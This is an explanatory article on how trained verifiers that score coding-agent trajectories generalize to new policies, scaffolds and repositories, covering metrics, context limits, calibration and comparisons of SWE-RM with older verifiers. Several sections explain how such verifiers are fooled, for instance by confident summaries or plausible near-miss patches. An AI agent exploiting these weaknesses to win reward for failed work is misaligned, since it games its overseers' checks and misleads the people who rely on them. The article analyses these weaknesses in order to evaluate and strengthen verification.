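# Generalization of trajectory verifiers to new agent models, scaffolds, repositories and websites

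## What does a trajectory verifier do, and what changes when the agent changes?

A trajectory verifier is a trained model that reads the record of an AI agent's attempt at a task and scores how likely the attempt is to have succeeded. An agent here is a language model, called the policy, together with the software around it, called the scaffold. The policy chooses an action, the scaffold carries it out and returns the result, and the loop repeats until the policy stops or runs out of steps. The scaffold includes the prompts, tools, tool-call format, context management and step limit. The trajectory is the full record of one attempt, with the policy's reasoning, its tool calls, the environment's outputs and the final result.

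Verifiers are useful when work is hard to check. A bug fix may come without tests, or its tests may run only on a carefully prepared machine, and an order placed on a shopping site has no test suite. A verifier can pick the best of several attempts, flag a doubtful one for a person to review, or supply the reward when developers train the agent further. But its training examples come from particular models and scaffolds working on particular repositories or websites, and developers often replace all of these. They therefore need to know whether the verifier still ranks good attempts above bad ones after a change and, if not, how much worse it has become.

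### From an issue to a chosen patch

Django, a Python web framework, checks usernames against a regular expression. The check used to accept names that ended in a line break, because the expression ended with `$`, which in Python also matches just before a final line break. The maintainers replaced `$` with `\Z`, which matches only at the very end of the string, in both the ASCII and Unicode username validators.

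This issue is now one of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, the benchmark that most results about coding verifiers come from. According to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), each task pairs a resolved GitHub issue from one of 12 open-source Python repositories with hidden tests. Some of the tests fail on the old code and pass once the bug is fixed; the others check that the fix didn't break anything else. The agent gets the issue and the code from before the fix, but not the tests.

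Suppose an agent attempts the issue four times, with some randomness in the policy's output, so the number of candidates, K, is 4. Of these invented attempts, the first changes both validators. The second changes only the ASCII validator but still ends with a confident summary. The third strips line breaks before matching, so the bad name is still accepted in a cleaned form. The fourth reaches the step limit with the file half edited. Hidden tests would probably identify any correct patches at once, but they don't exist outside a benchmark, and someone has to choose one of the four patches to submit.

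A verifier makes that choice by scoring. Shum, Hui and colleagues (2025), in *SWE-RM*, put the whole interaction log and the final patch into a prompt that ends by asking whether the assistant resolved the user's request, yes or no. The verifier is itself a language model, so it assigns a log probability to each answer, l_yes and l_no, and the score is

score = exp(l_yes) / (exp(l_yes) + exp(l_no))

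If the model puts 60% on "yes", 20% on "no" and the rest on other words, the score is 0.60 / 0.80 = 0.75. *Training Software Engineering Agents and Verifiers with SWE-Gym* (Pan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) had used the same rule for an early trained verifier of coding agents. Training uses the same prompt. Tests label each past attempt as resolved or not, and fine-tuning raises the probability of the right answer. Shum and colleagues trained on about 100,000 labelled trajectories. At selection time, the system picks the candidate with the highest score.

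SWE-RM is an outcome verifier, which scores a finished attempt, whereas a process verifier scores individual steps or actions. It is also execution-free, so it scores the trajectory without running anything. An execution-based verifier runs tests, which a model sometimes writes for this purpose. Papers also call trained verifiers reward models or critics.

### The metrics, on sixteen invented scores

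Suppose a verifier has scored four attempts at each of four tasks.

| Task | Scores of successful attempts | Scores of failed attempts | Top-scored attempt | Success–failure pairs in the right order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.95, 0.93, 0.91 | 0.97 | failed | 0 of 3 |
| B | 0.94, 0.92, 0.86 | 0.88 | succeeded | 2 of 3 |
| C | 0.58, 0.42 | 0.54, 0.46 | succeeded | 2 of 4 |
| D | none | 0.18, 0.14, 0.08, 0.04 | failed | no pairs |

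Pass@1 is the success rate of a single attempt, which is also the expected result of picking a candidate at random. Here it is 8 of 16, or 50%. Best@K (also written RM@K or TTS@K) is the success rate of the candidate the verifier picks from K. The verifier picks a successful candidate for B and C but a failed one for A, and D has no successful candidates, so Best@4 is 2 of 4, or 50%. Oracle pass@K is the share of tasks for which at least one candidate succeeds, here 75%. No method that only selects among the candidates can exceed it. *LLM-as-an-Improver* (2026) states this limit formally, and it holds whether or not the attempts are independent.

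Recovered headroom combines the three:

recovered headroom = (Best@K − pass@1) / (oracle pass@K − pass@1)

For the table, this is (50 − 50) / (75 − 50) = 0. A perfect verifier gets 1, and one that prefers failures gets a negative score. The measure is important for comparing agents because the raw gain shrinks when there is less room to improve. SWE-RM raised the score of Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder-Flash on SWE-bench Verified from 51.6% to 62.0%, and that of the stronger Qwen3-Coder-Max from 67.0% to 74.6%. The smaller gain on the stronger model doesn't necessarily mean that SWE-RM ranked its trajectories less well.

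AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen successful trajectory scores higher than a randomly chosen failed one, with ties counting half. The table gives 8 × 8 = 64 pairs of one success and one failure. The success scores higher in 51 of them, so the AUC is 0.80.

The expected calibration error (ECE) measures how closely scores match actual success rates, such as whether attempts scored 0.9 succeed 90% of the time. To calculate it, one sorts the scores into bins (Shum and colleagues use ten), finds the gap in each bin between the average score and the share of attempts that succeeded, and averages the gaps, weighting each by the number of scores in its bin. The ECE for the table is 0.13. Two thirds of it comes from scores above 0.8, which are too high. The two scores between 0.8 and 0.9 average 0.87, but only one of those attempts succeeded.

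### Why a good pooled AUC can hide a useless ranking

The verifier in the table picks no better than a random draw, even though its AUC of 0.80 is higher than the 0.783 that Shum and colleagues report for SWE-RM on Qwen3-Coder-Flash. It correctly orders only 4 of the 10 pairs in which both attempts are at the same task, which is worse than chance. It does better on pairs that cross tasks, ordering 47 of 54 correctly, because it gives high scores to everything on the easy tasks A and B and low scores to everything on D, but this doesn't help in choosing among four patches for one issue.

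Bulut (2026), in *It's the Problem, Not the Path*, writes the pooled figure as a weighted average:

pooled AUC = λ × within-task AUC + (1 − λ) × between-task AUC

where λ is the share of success–failure pairs that come from the same task. In the table λ is 10/64, and 0.16 × 0.40 + 0.84 × 0.87 gives back the 0.80. With equally many attempts per task, λ cannot exceed one divided by the number of tasks. Shum and colleagues pool 32 attempts at each of 500 tasks, so at most one pair in 500 tests the comparison that selection depends on. Within-task ranking could go from perfect to exactly backwards and the pooled AUC would move by 0.002 at most.

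Scoring every attempt in the table with its task's success rate (0.75, 0.75, 0.50 and 0) raises the pooled AUC to 0.81 and lowers the ECE to zero without using the trajectories at all. Within each task, all four scores are tied. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues, 2026) found the same effect in real agent runs. More than 99.93% of the pairs it examined came from different combinations of model and task, and a predictor that used only difficulty reached a pooled AUC of up to 0.945 but stayed at 0.500 within each combination. Monitors that saw only the start of each run reached a within-task AUC of 0.50 to 0.55. The signal grew stronger later in the run, so these low figures do not apply to verifiers that read a finished attempt.

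Within-task ranking can be good. In *Repository-Grounded Rubrics for Execution-Free Evaluation of Coding Agents*, Gerek, Zahorulko and colleagues (2026) had one model write a checklist for each task in SWE-bench Verified and another grade finished patches against it. The mean within-task AUC was 0.826 over the 400 tasks that had both a successful and a failed patch, which the measure requires. The grader was a prompted judge, not a trained verifier. The patches also came from fifteen different systems, so some of the 0.826 may come from telling strong systems from weak ones.

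Shum and colleagues' comparison of verifiers contains a real case of the mismatch. On candidates from Qwen3-Coder-Flash, the SWE-Gym verifier had a pooled AUC of 0.776, almost equal to SWE-RM's 0.783. But when each verifier picked from 32 candidates, the SWE-Gym verifier's picks succeeded 51.2% of the time and SWE-RM's 62.0%, compared with 51.6% for a single attempt. There may be several causes, such as the SWE-Gym verifier's limit of about 32,000 tokens, which is too short for long trajectories, but none was visible in the AUC. In the opposite case, two early verifiers from the same project raised the success rate by similar amounts (4.7 and 4.5 points), even though their AUCs differed by 0.095.

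AUC averages over all pairs of successful and failed attempts, while Best@K depends only on the attempt with the highest score. Suppose a verifier is perfect except that each failed attempt has a 3% chance of outscoring every success. Its within-task AUC is 0.97. But on a task with 16 failures among 32 candidates, a failure gets the highest score 39% of the time, if these errors are independent. Best@K, compared with pass@1 and the oracle on the same candidates, is therefore the best evidence of how well a verifier selects. Within-task AUC is a decent second, and pooled AUC on its own is weak evidence.

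### Sampling error, and the state of the benchmark

Best@K is the share of tasks solved, so it has sampling error. At 60% success on 500 tasks, the standard error is √(0.6 × 0.4 / 500), or about 2.2 points, and the 95% interval is roughly ±4.3 points. The difference between two independent results of this kind has a standard error of 3.1 points, so a 3-point drop on a new agent may be due to sampling error alone.

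Two verifiers choosing from the same candidates can be compared much more precisely, because only tasks on which exactly one succeeds affect the difference. If one verifier alone succeeds on 35 of 500 tasks and the other alone on 15, the difference is 4 points with a standard error of 1.4. Results for single repositories are far less precise. SWE-bench Verified has 44 tasks from Sphinx, a documentation tool, so a 60% success rate on them has a standard error of 7.4 points. Shum and colleagues report the mean and variance over five random draws for fewer than 32 candidates, but their headline figures use all 32 and are single values with no variance.

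In February 2026 OpenAI reported that it had audited 138 often-failed SWE-bench Verified tasks and found material flaws in the tests or descriptions of at least 59.4% of them. It also reported that every frontier model it tested could reproduce some fixes or task details from memory. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark and urged other developers to do the same. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page now carries the label "Flawed".

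The audit's 59.4% comes to about 82 tasks, a sixth of the benchmark, on which flawed tests may count a verifier's choice as a failure even when it ranks a correct patch first. This affects absolute scores more than comparisons between verifiers on the same candidates, since those verifiers are scored against the same faulty labels. Verifiers may also benefit from memorisation. A verifier built on a model that has seen the official fix might favour patches that resemble it, an advantage it would lose on a private repository.

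### Four things that can change

Return to the username bug and change one thing at a time.

- With a new policy in the same scaffold, the log keeps its format and its tools. The reasoning reads differently, the model may run more tests or fewer, and it makes different mistakes.
- With a new scaffold around the same policy, an edit that used to appear as a call to an editing tool may appear as a shell command. A different step limit or a different way of trimming old messages alters how much of the attempt is in the record at all.
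- With a new repository or task source, the agent stays the same and the code does not. A task source is the collection the tasks come from, and the bugs in it may be ones that users reported or ones that researchers planted.
- For web agents the website takes the place of the repository. The trajectory consists of pages, clicks and typed text, and a new site has its own layout and its own way of showing that an order went through.

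Any difference between the trajectories a verifier was trained on and those it has to score is a distribution shift. Many evaluations include less of this shift than they seem to. Hu and Chong (2026), in *SWE-CRITIX*, trained a verifier on trajectories from one model, Qwen3-Coder-480B, in one scaffold, OpenHands, and tested it on a random fifth of the issues. The dataset has 51,000 issues from 1,655 repositories, about 31 each, so nearly all the test issues must come from repositories that also appear in training. The verifier's 78% accuracy therefore measures how well it scores the same agent on new issues in mostly the same repositories. Hu and Chong list other models and scaffolds as future work.

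A new agent usually brings a change in both policy and scaffold, because developers release and submit the two as a pair. *Beyond Resolution Rates* (2026) analyses 19 agents from the SWE-bench Verified leaderboard, built from 8 scaffolds and 14 models, which could be paired in 112 ways. If each agent runs a single model, at least 9 of the 14 models appear in only one scaffold. For those models, we can't tell from these data whether a verifier's poor performance is due to the model or the scaffold.

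The effects of the model and the scaffold on success rates seem separable. *Agent psychometrics* (2026) splits an agent's ability into a model part and a scaffold part, and its predictions of which tasks the agent will solve are about as accurate as when it estimates a separate ability for each agent. It is less clear that a verifier's errors can be split this way, because a verifier reads the text of the attempt, where the scaffold determines what the policy sees and so influences what it does next. To separate the two effects, an experimenter has to run the same policy in two scaffolds, or two policies in the same scaffold, and score both sets of trajectories with the same verifier.

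## Why can a verifier that ranked well on one agent fail on another?

A new agent changes the text that a verifier reads, how often attempts succeed and how they fail. Some of these changes make the verifier put candidates in the wrong order, while others only make its scores too high or too low. Researchers have tested the effect of trajectory length directly on coding agents, but the best measurements for most of the other explanations come from maths answers and single programs.

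### Attempts that are too long to score

A language model can read only a limited amount of text at once. This limit, the context window, is a number of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. An attempt with a hundred steps of file listings and test output can easily exceed it. Shum and colleagues tested SWE-RM with five window sizes, picking from 32 attempts at each task:

| Context window | Trajectories it could score | Best@32 |
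|---|---|---|
| 16k | 0.5% | 66.8% |
| 32k | 12.5% | 67.4% |
| 64k | 88.3% | 70.6% |
| 128k | 99.5% | 73.0% |
| 256k | 100% | 74.4% |

These results appear to be for Qwen3-Coder-Max, which succeeds on 67.0% of single attempts. With a 16k window, SWE-RM could score almost no attempts, and its picks were no better than a random draw. With 32k, it could score about 4 of every 32 attempts and gained 0.4 points. With 256k, it could score them all and gained 7.4 points. Attempts that don't fit in the window can't be selected, even if they are correct, and Shum and colleagues note that hard tasks tend to have very long trajectories. The improvement from 128k to 256k is less certain than the others, because the larger window lets SWE-RM score only about 80 more of the 16,000 trajectories, and the 1.4-point gain amounts to seven tasks, which could be chance.

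A verifier that learned nothing wrong can still fail on a new agent because the agent's trajectories are too long for the verifier's context window. Jain, Singh and colleagues (2025) trained the *R2E-Gym* verifier with a 32k-token window. The trajectories they collected from Claude 3.5 Sonnet fit in it because they had capped them at 40 steps and 32,000 tokens. Shum and colleagues let their agents take up to 100 steps, and seven in eight of the resulting trajectories are too long for a 32k window.

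Short context windows probably explain much of why older verifiers do poorly on these agents. On Qwen3-Coder-Max, the SWE-Gym verifier, which also has a 32k window, picks attempts that succeed 65.4% of the time, 9.2 points less than SWE-RM's picks. Cutting SWE-RM's window to 32k lowers its success rate by 7 points. But window length can't explain the whole gap, because the verifier from DeepSWE, another open-source coding agent, reaches only 66.2% with a 76k window, while SWE-RM reaches 70.6% with 64k. A short window is the simplest of the possible causes of failure to fix. Shum and colleagues estimate that a 256k verifier needs about twice the GPU memory of a 32k one.

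### Shortcuts

A verifier that reads the whole attempt can also base its score on the wrong parts. Training teaches it to reward any feature that predicts success in the training trajectories, even one unrelated to the fix. Suppose the agents in the training data usually write a confident summary only after their tests pass. The verifier then learns to score confident summaries highly. If a new agent ends every attempt with a confident summary, even when it has fixed only one of Django's two username validators, its failures will get high scores too.

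A verifier can also learn to treat a policy's style as a sign of success if the training data mixes a strong policy with a weak one, because most of the successes may come from the strong one. Jain and colleagues trained their verifier on equal numbers of successes and failures, drawn from Claude and their own agent. An equal split overall removes this shortcut only if it also holds within each policy.

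Jain and colleagues fine-tuned a 14-billion-parameter verifier on 5,700 trajectories. To look for shortcuts in it, they trained further versions with parts of the input left out. Their agent made 26 attempts at each task in SWE-bench Verified, with a pass@1 of 34.4% and an oracle pass@26 of 64.4%. The last column below uses both rates.

| What the verifier reads | Accuracy | Best@26 | Recovered headroom |
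|---|---|---|---|
| Trajectory and final patch | 71.8% | 42.8% | 0.28 |
| Trajectory without the agent's thoughts | 68.8% | 41.4% | 0.23 |
| Final patch only | 68.0% | 37.6% | 0.11 |

The thoughts are the passages where the agent explains what it is doing. (The R2E-Gym project page labels the middle row as the trajectory minus thoughts.) Jain and colleagues conclude that the verifier relies heavily on features such as the thoughts, even though the patch alone determines whether the bug is gone.

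The figures support this only in part. Removing the whole trajectory lowers Best@26 by 5.2 points, but the trajectory also contains the output of the agent's own tests, which is good evidence. Removing only the thoughts lowers it by 1.4 points, or seven tasks, which could be chance. The accuracy results fit the conclusion better, because accuracy falls by 3.1 points without the thoughts, nearly as much as with the patch alone.

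They also examined the verifier's attention, the mechanism that weights earlier text when a language model produces its next word. When the verifier answered "yes" for one failed attempt at an issue in SymPy, a Python library for algebra, it gave the most weight to the agent's list of what it had achieved and a passage that began "Great! The fix works." This is a single trajectory, and a high attention weight doesn't prove that the score would change if the passage were removed.

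A direct test would keep the code fixed and change how it is presented. *Aletheia* (Venkatkrishna, Paul and Gurevych, 2026) came close to this with verifiers that pick the one correct program from a list of two to five. It used known biases of language-model judges to make the wrong programs look better and the correct ones look worse. The best verifier, which had 14 billion parameters and could reason for up to 16,384 tokens during training, picked the correct program 88.0% of the time before these changes and 83.7% after. A verifier of the same size with a limit of 4,096 tokens fell from 73.2% to 58.1%. Random guessing would get about 32%.

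Surface cues can mislead trained code verifiers, and longer reasoning seems to protect against this. SWE-RM and the R2E-Gym verifier answer in a single token without reasoning first, so they may be easier to mislead. This is a guess, because the evidence comes from short competition programs, which are very different from trajectories.

A verifier can avoid shortcuts in the trajectory by not reading it. *Scalable Supervising Software Agents with Patch Reasoner* (2025) does this with R4P, a verifier that reasons about the patch and doesn't need the trajectory. The patch-only row in the table above shows roughly how much performance a verifier loses this way on a familiar agent. Patch-only verifiers might make up for that loss on unfamiliar agents, but Jain and colleagues' experiment can't show whether they do, because the same agent wrote all the patches. Patches also have their own style,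 and *Agentic Rubrics as Contextual Verifiers for SWE Agents* (2026) warns that execution-free verifiers sometimes respond to stylistic patterns instead of whether the code works.

### Failures that look more like successes

Weak agents often fail visibly, for example by running out of steps with a file half edited or by writing tests that crash. A strong agent is more likely to submit a clean-looking patch that misses one case, so even a verifier that doesn't rely on spurious cues has less evidence of failure.

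In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) had 15 models answer questions in maths, general knowledge and reasoning, then prompted the same models to judge the answers as correct or incorrect. When judging maths solutions, Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong ones by Llama-3.1-8B but only 17% of the wrong ones by the stronger Qwen3-32B. The comparison used only problems on which every model had given at least one wrong answer, so the gap is not simply due to the strong model failing on different problems. Most judges accepted most correct solutions, whichever model wrote them. The study also found that stronger models' solutions contained fewer surface-level errors, such as self-contradictions.

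Tests have a similar weakness. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, found that wrong programs by stronger models pass incomplete test suites more often. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, replicated this on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems. HumanEval's basic tests accept 1.5% of wrong programs by Vicuna-7B, an early open model, and 31% of those by GPT-4o.

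We can't tell from either result whether ranking suffers. A verifier might score all of the stronger model's answers higher, right and wrong alike. More wrong answers would then pass a fixed cut-off, but the right ones would still rank above them. Iyengar checked this for 19 reward models on 500 maths problems. With a fixed cut-off, 16 of the 19 passed wrong answers by Llama-3.1-70B more often than wrong answers by Llama-3.1-8B. When Iyengar set a separate cut-off for each Llama model, so that 90% of its correct answers passed, only 9 of the 19 passed the stronger model's wrong answers more often, about what chance would give.

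For these reward models, the problem was mostly the level of the scores. I would not generalize far from this result, because it covers one pair of related models at one cut-off, and Best@K depends on the highest scores.

Venkatkrishna and colleagues separately tested the effects of stronger program-writing models and of wrong programs that come closer to working, two changes that usually happen together. They trained verifiers on lists of programs by weak models, in which every wrong program passed at most half of its tests. Accuracy fell by 4.85% on average when stronger models wrote the programs under the same limit, and by 14.2% when weak models wrote them but the wrong ones passed 70% to 90% of their tests. The best verifier picked correctly 83.7% of the time with stronger models, but only 66.8% of the time when the wrong programs came closer to passing.

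If this holds for agents, a new policy is dangerous mainly when it produces more near-misses. The same pattern may also explain why Zhou and colleagues found a much larger effect, since they let the quality of the wrong answers vary with the model. None of these experiments used agent trajectories. A trajectory offers evidence that a bare program doesn't, such as test output, but it also leaves more room for a convincing explanation of a wrong fix.

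### Wrong scores in the right order

Suppose that the new agent simply succeeds more often. Its successes look like the old agent's successes and its failures like the old agent's failures, and only the proportions differ. Bayes' rule then gives the exact effect on the scores. Let π be the old success rate and s a score that was well calibrated at that rate. Then

s / (1 − s) = L × π / (1 − π)

where L is the likelihood ratio, meaning how many times more likely a successful attempt is than a failed one to produce this trajectory. L doesn't depend on the success rate. If the rate changes to π′, the correct score s′ satisfies

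s′ / (1 − s′) = s / (1 − s) × [π′ / (1 − π′)] / [π / (1 − π)]

When the success rate rises from 50% to 75%, the odds of success rise from 1:1 to 3:1, so the odds for every attempt should triple. A score of 0.5 should become 0.75, 0.1 should become 0.25, and 0.9 should become 0.96. Tripling the odds for every attempt doesn't change their order, so the verifier still chooses the same one.

A change in the success rate can hurt a verifier's calibration even if it ranks attempts as well as before. For example, a verifier might give every attempt a score of either 0.8 or 0.2, with 80% of successes and 20% of failures getting the higher score. At a success rate of 50%, it is perfectly calibrated. At 75%, attempts scored 0.8 succeed 92% of the time and those scored 0.2 succeed 43% of the time. The expected calibration error (ECE) rises from zero to 0.16, while the AUC stays at 0.80.

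The success rate may rise a lot on some tasks and hardly at all on others. This doesn't affect selection either, because all the candidates for one task share the same multiplier, but it can change the pooled AUC, since the successes and failures now come from a different mix of tasks.

Shum and colleagues' results show something like this pattern. Qwen3-Coder-Flash succeeds on 51.6% of single attempts and Qwen3-Coder-Max on 67.0%. From Flash to Max, the SWE-Gym verifier's ECE rises from 0.223 to 0.283, while its pooled AUC falls only from 0.776 to 0.752. By the formula above, that change in success rate could move the correct value of a score by up to 0.16, more than enough to account for the rise in ECE. But the two policies also differ in other ways, so this doesn't prove that the change in success rate caused the rise.

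Calibration matters when someone compares a score with a fixed cut-off, for instance to decide which patches a person should review. A badly placed cut-off can lower the success rate. When Iyengar applied a cut-off of 0.5 to the R2E-Gym verifier's scores with only one attempt per task, the success rate fell from 32.5% to 25.1%, because the cut-off rejected correct patches and left nothing to submit in their place.

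If only the success rate has changed, developers can correct the scores without retraining by estimating the new rate. Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues (2026), in *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers*, combine many verifiers using a form of Bayes' rule that keeps the success rate as a separate term. They estimate this rate from a labelled 1% of the test data, which can be as little as 5 to 10 questions with their answers. A sample this small gives only a rough estimate, but it may still be better than keeping the old rate.

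The correction works only if nothing else has changed, but an agent that fails less often usually also fails in different ways. L then changes more for some attempts than for others, which can change their ranking.

### Rare high scores for wrong attempts

The earlier example of a verifier that is perfect except for rare high scores extends to any number of candidates. Let p be the probability that an attempt succeeds, and e the probability that a wrong attempt outscores every correct one. Each attempt is then of one of three kinds: correct, wrong with a low score, or wrong with a very high score. The verifier picks a correct attempt if there are no wrong attempts with very high scores and at least one attempt is correct. The chance of this is

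Best@K = (1 − (1 − p)e)^K − ((1 − p)(1 − e))^K

The first term is the chance that no wrong attempt gets a very high score. The second subtracts the cases in which every attempt is wrong with a low score, so that there is nothing correct to pick. With p = 0.5 the results are:

| K | Oracle pass@K | Best@K, e = 0.01 | Best@K, e = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.0% | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| 4 | 93.8% | 92.0% | 85.3% |
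| 8 | 99.6% | 95.7% | 81.4% |
| 32 | nearly 100% | 85.2% | 44.5% |

Adding attempts improves Best@K at first, because at least one is more likely to be correct, but eventually lowers it, because the verifier has more chances to rank a wrong one first. Best@K peaks at K = 7 for e = 0.01 and at K = 5 for e = 0.05. With 32 candidates and e = 0.05, the verifier does worse than picking at random, even though its within-task AUC is 0.95.

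A small rise in e can do little harm or a lot of harm, depending on K. If e is 0.01 on the old agent and 0.05 on the new one, the loss is 6.7 points with 4 candidates and 40.7 points with 32, so a test with few candidates can easily miss the problem.

The model assumes that attempts are independent and that p and e are the same for every task, but real attempts often repeat one another. If an agent keeps producing the same plausible but wrong fix, the verifier will probably score all the copies alike. In the extreme case, the verifier ranks every wrong attempt above every correct one on 5% of tasks and ranks perfectly on the rest. The average within-task AUC is still 0.95, but Best@32 is 95.0% instead of 44.5%, and the curve levels off instead of falling.

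Iyengar proves more generally that, for independent candidates, Best@K approaches the success rate among attempts in the highest score range as K grows. Best@K therefore eventually falls to zero if that range contains only wrong attempts, as in the model above, and levels off if it contains mostly correct ones. For the R2E-Gym verifier, Iyengar reports a within-task AUC of 0.75 and finds that the verifier accepts patches more readily on easy issues. A single value of e for all tasks is too simple for this verifier, since letting error rates vary between issues cut the error in forecasts of how well score cut-offs would work from 5.35 to 2.74 points.

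A verifier's rare errors also matter more when few attempts are correct. *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) makes this point about maths problems that a model solves only after many tries. Suppose a verifier accepts every correct answer and 5% of wrong ones. If half of all answers are correct, about 5% of the accepted ones are wrong. If only 2% are correct, 71% of the accepted ones are wrong. A verifier that works well on a strong agent may therefore be of little use on a weak one, even if its error rates are the same.

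In practice, selection performance can level off or fall as the number of candidates grows. In *Large Language Monkeys* (2024), selection with a reward model stopped improving at around 100 samples, while the share of problems with at least one correct sample eventually passed 95%. The R2E-Gym verifier's Best@K also levelled off, at 42.8%. Shum and colleagues saw Best@K fall with more candidates for some verifiers trained on fewer than 5,000 trajectories. They attribute the drop to verifiers occasionally giving high scores to wrong attempts of an unfamiliar kind. Stroebl and colleagues found that when wrong answers carry a penalty, the best number of attempts is often below 10.

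## Does ranking hold up when a different or stronger model produces the candidates?

Shum and colleagues compared three trained verifiers, and only one kept ranking well as the policies (the models producing the candidates) got stronger. Three policies each made 32 attempts at every task in SWE-bench Verified, all in the OpenHands scaffold, and every verifier picked from the same attempts. From weakest to strongest, the policies were OpenHands-LM-32B (an open model with 32 billion parameters), Qwen3-Coder-Flash and Qwen3-Coder-Max. The column headings give each policy's pass@1, and the cells give Best@32 with the gain over pass@1 in brackets.

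| Verifier | What it uses | OpenHands-LM-32B (37.2%) | Qwen3-Coder-Flash (51.6%) | Qwen3-Coder-Max (67.0%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-RM | trajectory and patch | 48.8% (+11.6) | 62.0% (+10.4) | 74.6% (+7.6) |
| DeepSWE, execution-free | trajectory and patch | 44.6% (+7.4) | 53.2% (+1.6) | 66.2% (−0.8) |
| SWE-Gym | trajectory | 41.6% (+4.4) | 51.2% (−0.4) | 65.4% (−1.6) |
| DeepSWE, execution-based | test results | 44.2% (+7.0) | 54.6% (+3.0) | 67.6% (+0.6) |
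| Agentless | test results | 42.4% (+5.2) | 52.6% (+1.0) | 65.0% (−2.0) |

The last two rows are execution-based methods, included for comparison, which rank patches by how many model-written tests they pass.

On Qwen3-Coder-Max, the two older trained verifiers did no better than picking an attempt at random. Their slightly lower scores could be noise, because the success rate of one random attempt per task has a standard error of up to 2.1 points. SWE-RM's lead over them is far too large to be noise. Its picks solved 46 more tasks than the SWE-Gym verifier's picks from the same attempts.

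### The baseline and the headroom

The 37.2% baseline for OpenHands-LM-32B is less certain than the other two. It comes from a chart by Shum and colleagues that includes some figures from other work, so it may not be the average success rate of the 32 attempts that the verifiers scored. If the true rate were 42%, the SWE-Gym verifier would have gained nothing on this policy either, and the apparent decline of the older verifiers would disappear.

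Comparing the verifiers with each other avoids the baseline problem, because they selected from the same attempts. SWE-RM leads the SWE-Gym verifier by 7.2 points on the weakest policy, 10.8 on Flash and 9.2 on Max. It leads DeepSWE's trained verifier by 4.2, 8.8 and 8.4 points. So the older verifiers fall further behind SWE-RM on the two stronger policies than on the weakest.

SWE-RM's own gain also shrinks, from 11.6 to 7.6 points, but so does the room for improvement. Its picks turned 18% of OpenHands-LM-32B's failures into successes, 21% of Flash's and 23% of Max's. Shum and colleagues don't report oracle pass@32, so we can't calculate recovered headroom exactly, but it must be at least as high as these percentages because the oracle can't exceed 100%.

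The missing oracle score matters less for the older verifiers, because a verifier with no gain has recovered none of the headroom, however large it was. Max had at least 7.6 points of headroom, since SWE-RM gained that much on it. DeepSWE's execution-based method gained 0.6 points on Max, so it recovered at most 8% of the headroom.

### AUC gave no warning

A developer who watched only AUC would have thought that the older verifiers coped well with the stronger policies:

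| Verifier | AUC on OpenHands-LM-32B | AUC on Flash | AUC on Max |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-RM | 0.748 | 0.783 | 0.768 |
| DeepSWE, execution-free | 0.732 | 0.758 | 0.740 |
| SWE-Gym | 0.718 | 0.776 | 0.752 |

All three verifiers had higher AUCs on Flash and Max than on the weakest policy. The SWE-Gym verifier's AUC was 0.058 higher on Flash than on OpenHands-LM-32B, but using it to select among candidates no longer produced a gain on Flash. These AUCs are pooled across tasks, so they barely measure how well a verifier ranks candidates within a task.

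The SWE-Gym verifier's reported AUC of 0.752 for Max is also odd, because only about one in eight of these trajectories fits in the verifier's 32k-token window. If the others had received no score, pairs of unscored attempts would count as ties, and the AUC over all the trajectories could not have exceeded about 0.69, even if the verifier had ordered all the remaining pairs correctly. Shum and colleagues must therefore have shortened the long trajectories, left them out of the AUC, or run the verifier on longer texts than it was designed for. If they left them out, the AUC and Best@32 describe different sets of attempts.

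There was a warning sign in the calibration of two verifiers. The SWE-Gym verifier's ECE rose from 0.164 on the weakest policy to 0.223 and then 0.283, and DeepSWE's rose from 0.118 to 0.139. SWE-RM's fell from 0.080 to 0.047. One likely reason is that Shum and colleagues trained it on two successful trajectories for every failed one, a success rate of 67%, the same as Max's.

But a poorly calibrated verifier can still rank candidates well. In a separate experiment, Shum and colleagues trained a verifier on one success for every eight failures. Its ECE was 0.349 on Flash and 0.541 on Max, so its scores must have been mostly far too low. The candidates it picked still succeeded 60.2% of the time on Flash and 70.6% on Max, compared with 62.0% and 71.0% for a verifier trained on the two-to-one mix. A rise in ECE on a new policy is therefore a reason to test selection there, but it doesn't show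 that selection has become worse.

### What made the older verifiers fail

The test changed one thing at a time across policies, but not across verifiers. SWE-RM differs from the older two in almost every respect:

| | SWE-Gym | DeepSWE, execution-free | SWE-RM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training trajectories | 2,636 | not disclosed | about 100,000 |
| Repositories in training | 11 | 10 | about 170 |
| Policies in training | several | not disclosed | Qwen3-Coder-Max, Qwen3-Coder-Flash, Claude Sonnet 4 |
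| Context window | 32k | 76k | 256k |

Only some of these results are evidence of transfer. As the row on policies shows, SWE-RM was trained on trajectories from both Qwen3-Coder models, Flash and Max, on different tasks, so only OpenHands-LM-32B was new to it. Its 11.6-point gain there is good evidence that it transfers to a weaker policy, subject to the doubt about the baseline. The Flash and Max results measure how well it ranks candidates from policies it was trained on.

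Familiarity with the policy probably doesn't explain most of its lead, though. In an ablation, a verifier trained only on Claude's trajectories came within 0.4 points of one trained on the tested policy's own trajectories. The training tasks don't explain much of the lead either. When Shum and colleagues used their own method to train a verifier only on SWE-Gym tasks, its picks succeeded 58.8% of the time on Flash and 71.4% on Max, which is 7.6 and 6.0 points more than the original SWE-Gym verifier's picks. On Flash, both verifiers had a pooled AUC of 0.776.

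The remaining factors are the base model, the context window, the amount of training data and the choice of policies in training. The SWE-Gym verifier was trained on 2,636 trajectories, which is in the range where Shum and colleagues sometimes saw Best@K fall as the number of candidates grew. Their paper doesn't vary these factors one at a time on the original SWE-Gym or DeepSWE verifier, so we can't tell how much each contributed to the loss.

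The gains from the two execution-based methods shrink in much the same way, from 7.0 to 0.6 points for DeepSWE's tests and from 5.2 to −2.0 for Agentless. These methods don't use the trajectory, so its length and the policy's style can't explain the drop. The patches themselves must be harder to tell apart, probably because a stronger model's wrong patches come closer to working and therefore pass more of the tests, as the studies of short programs found.

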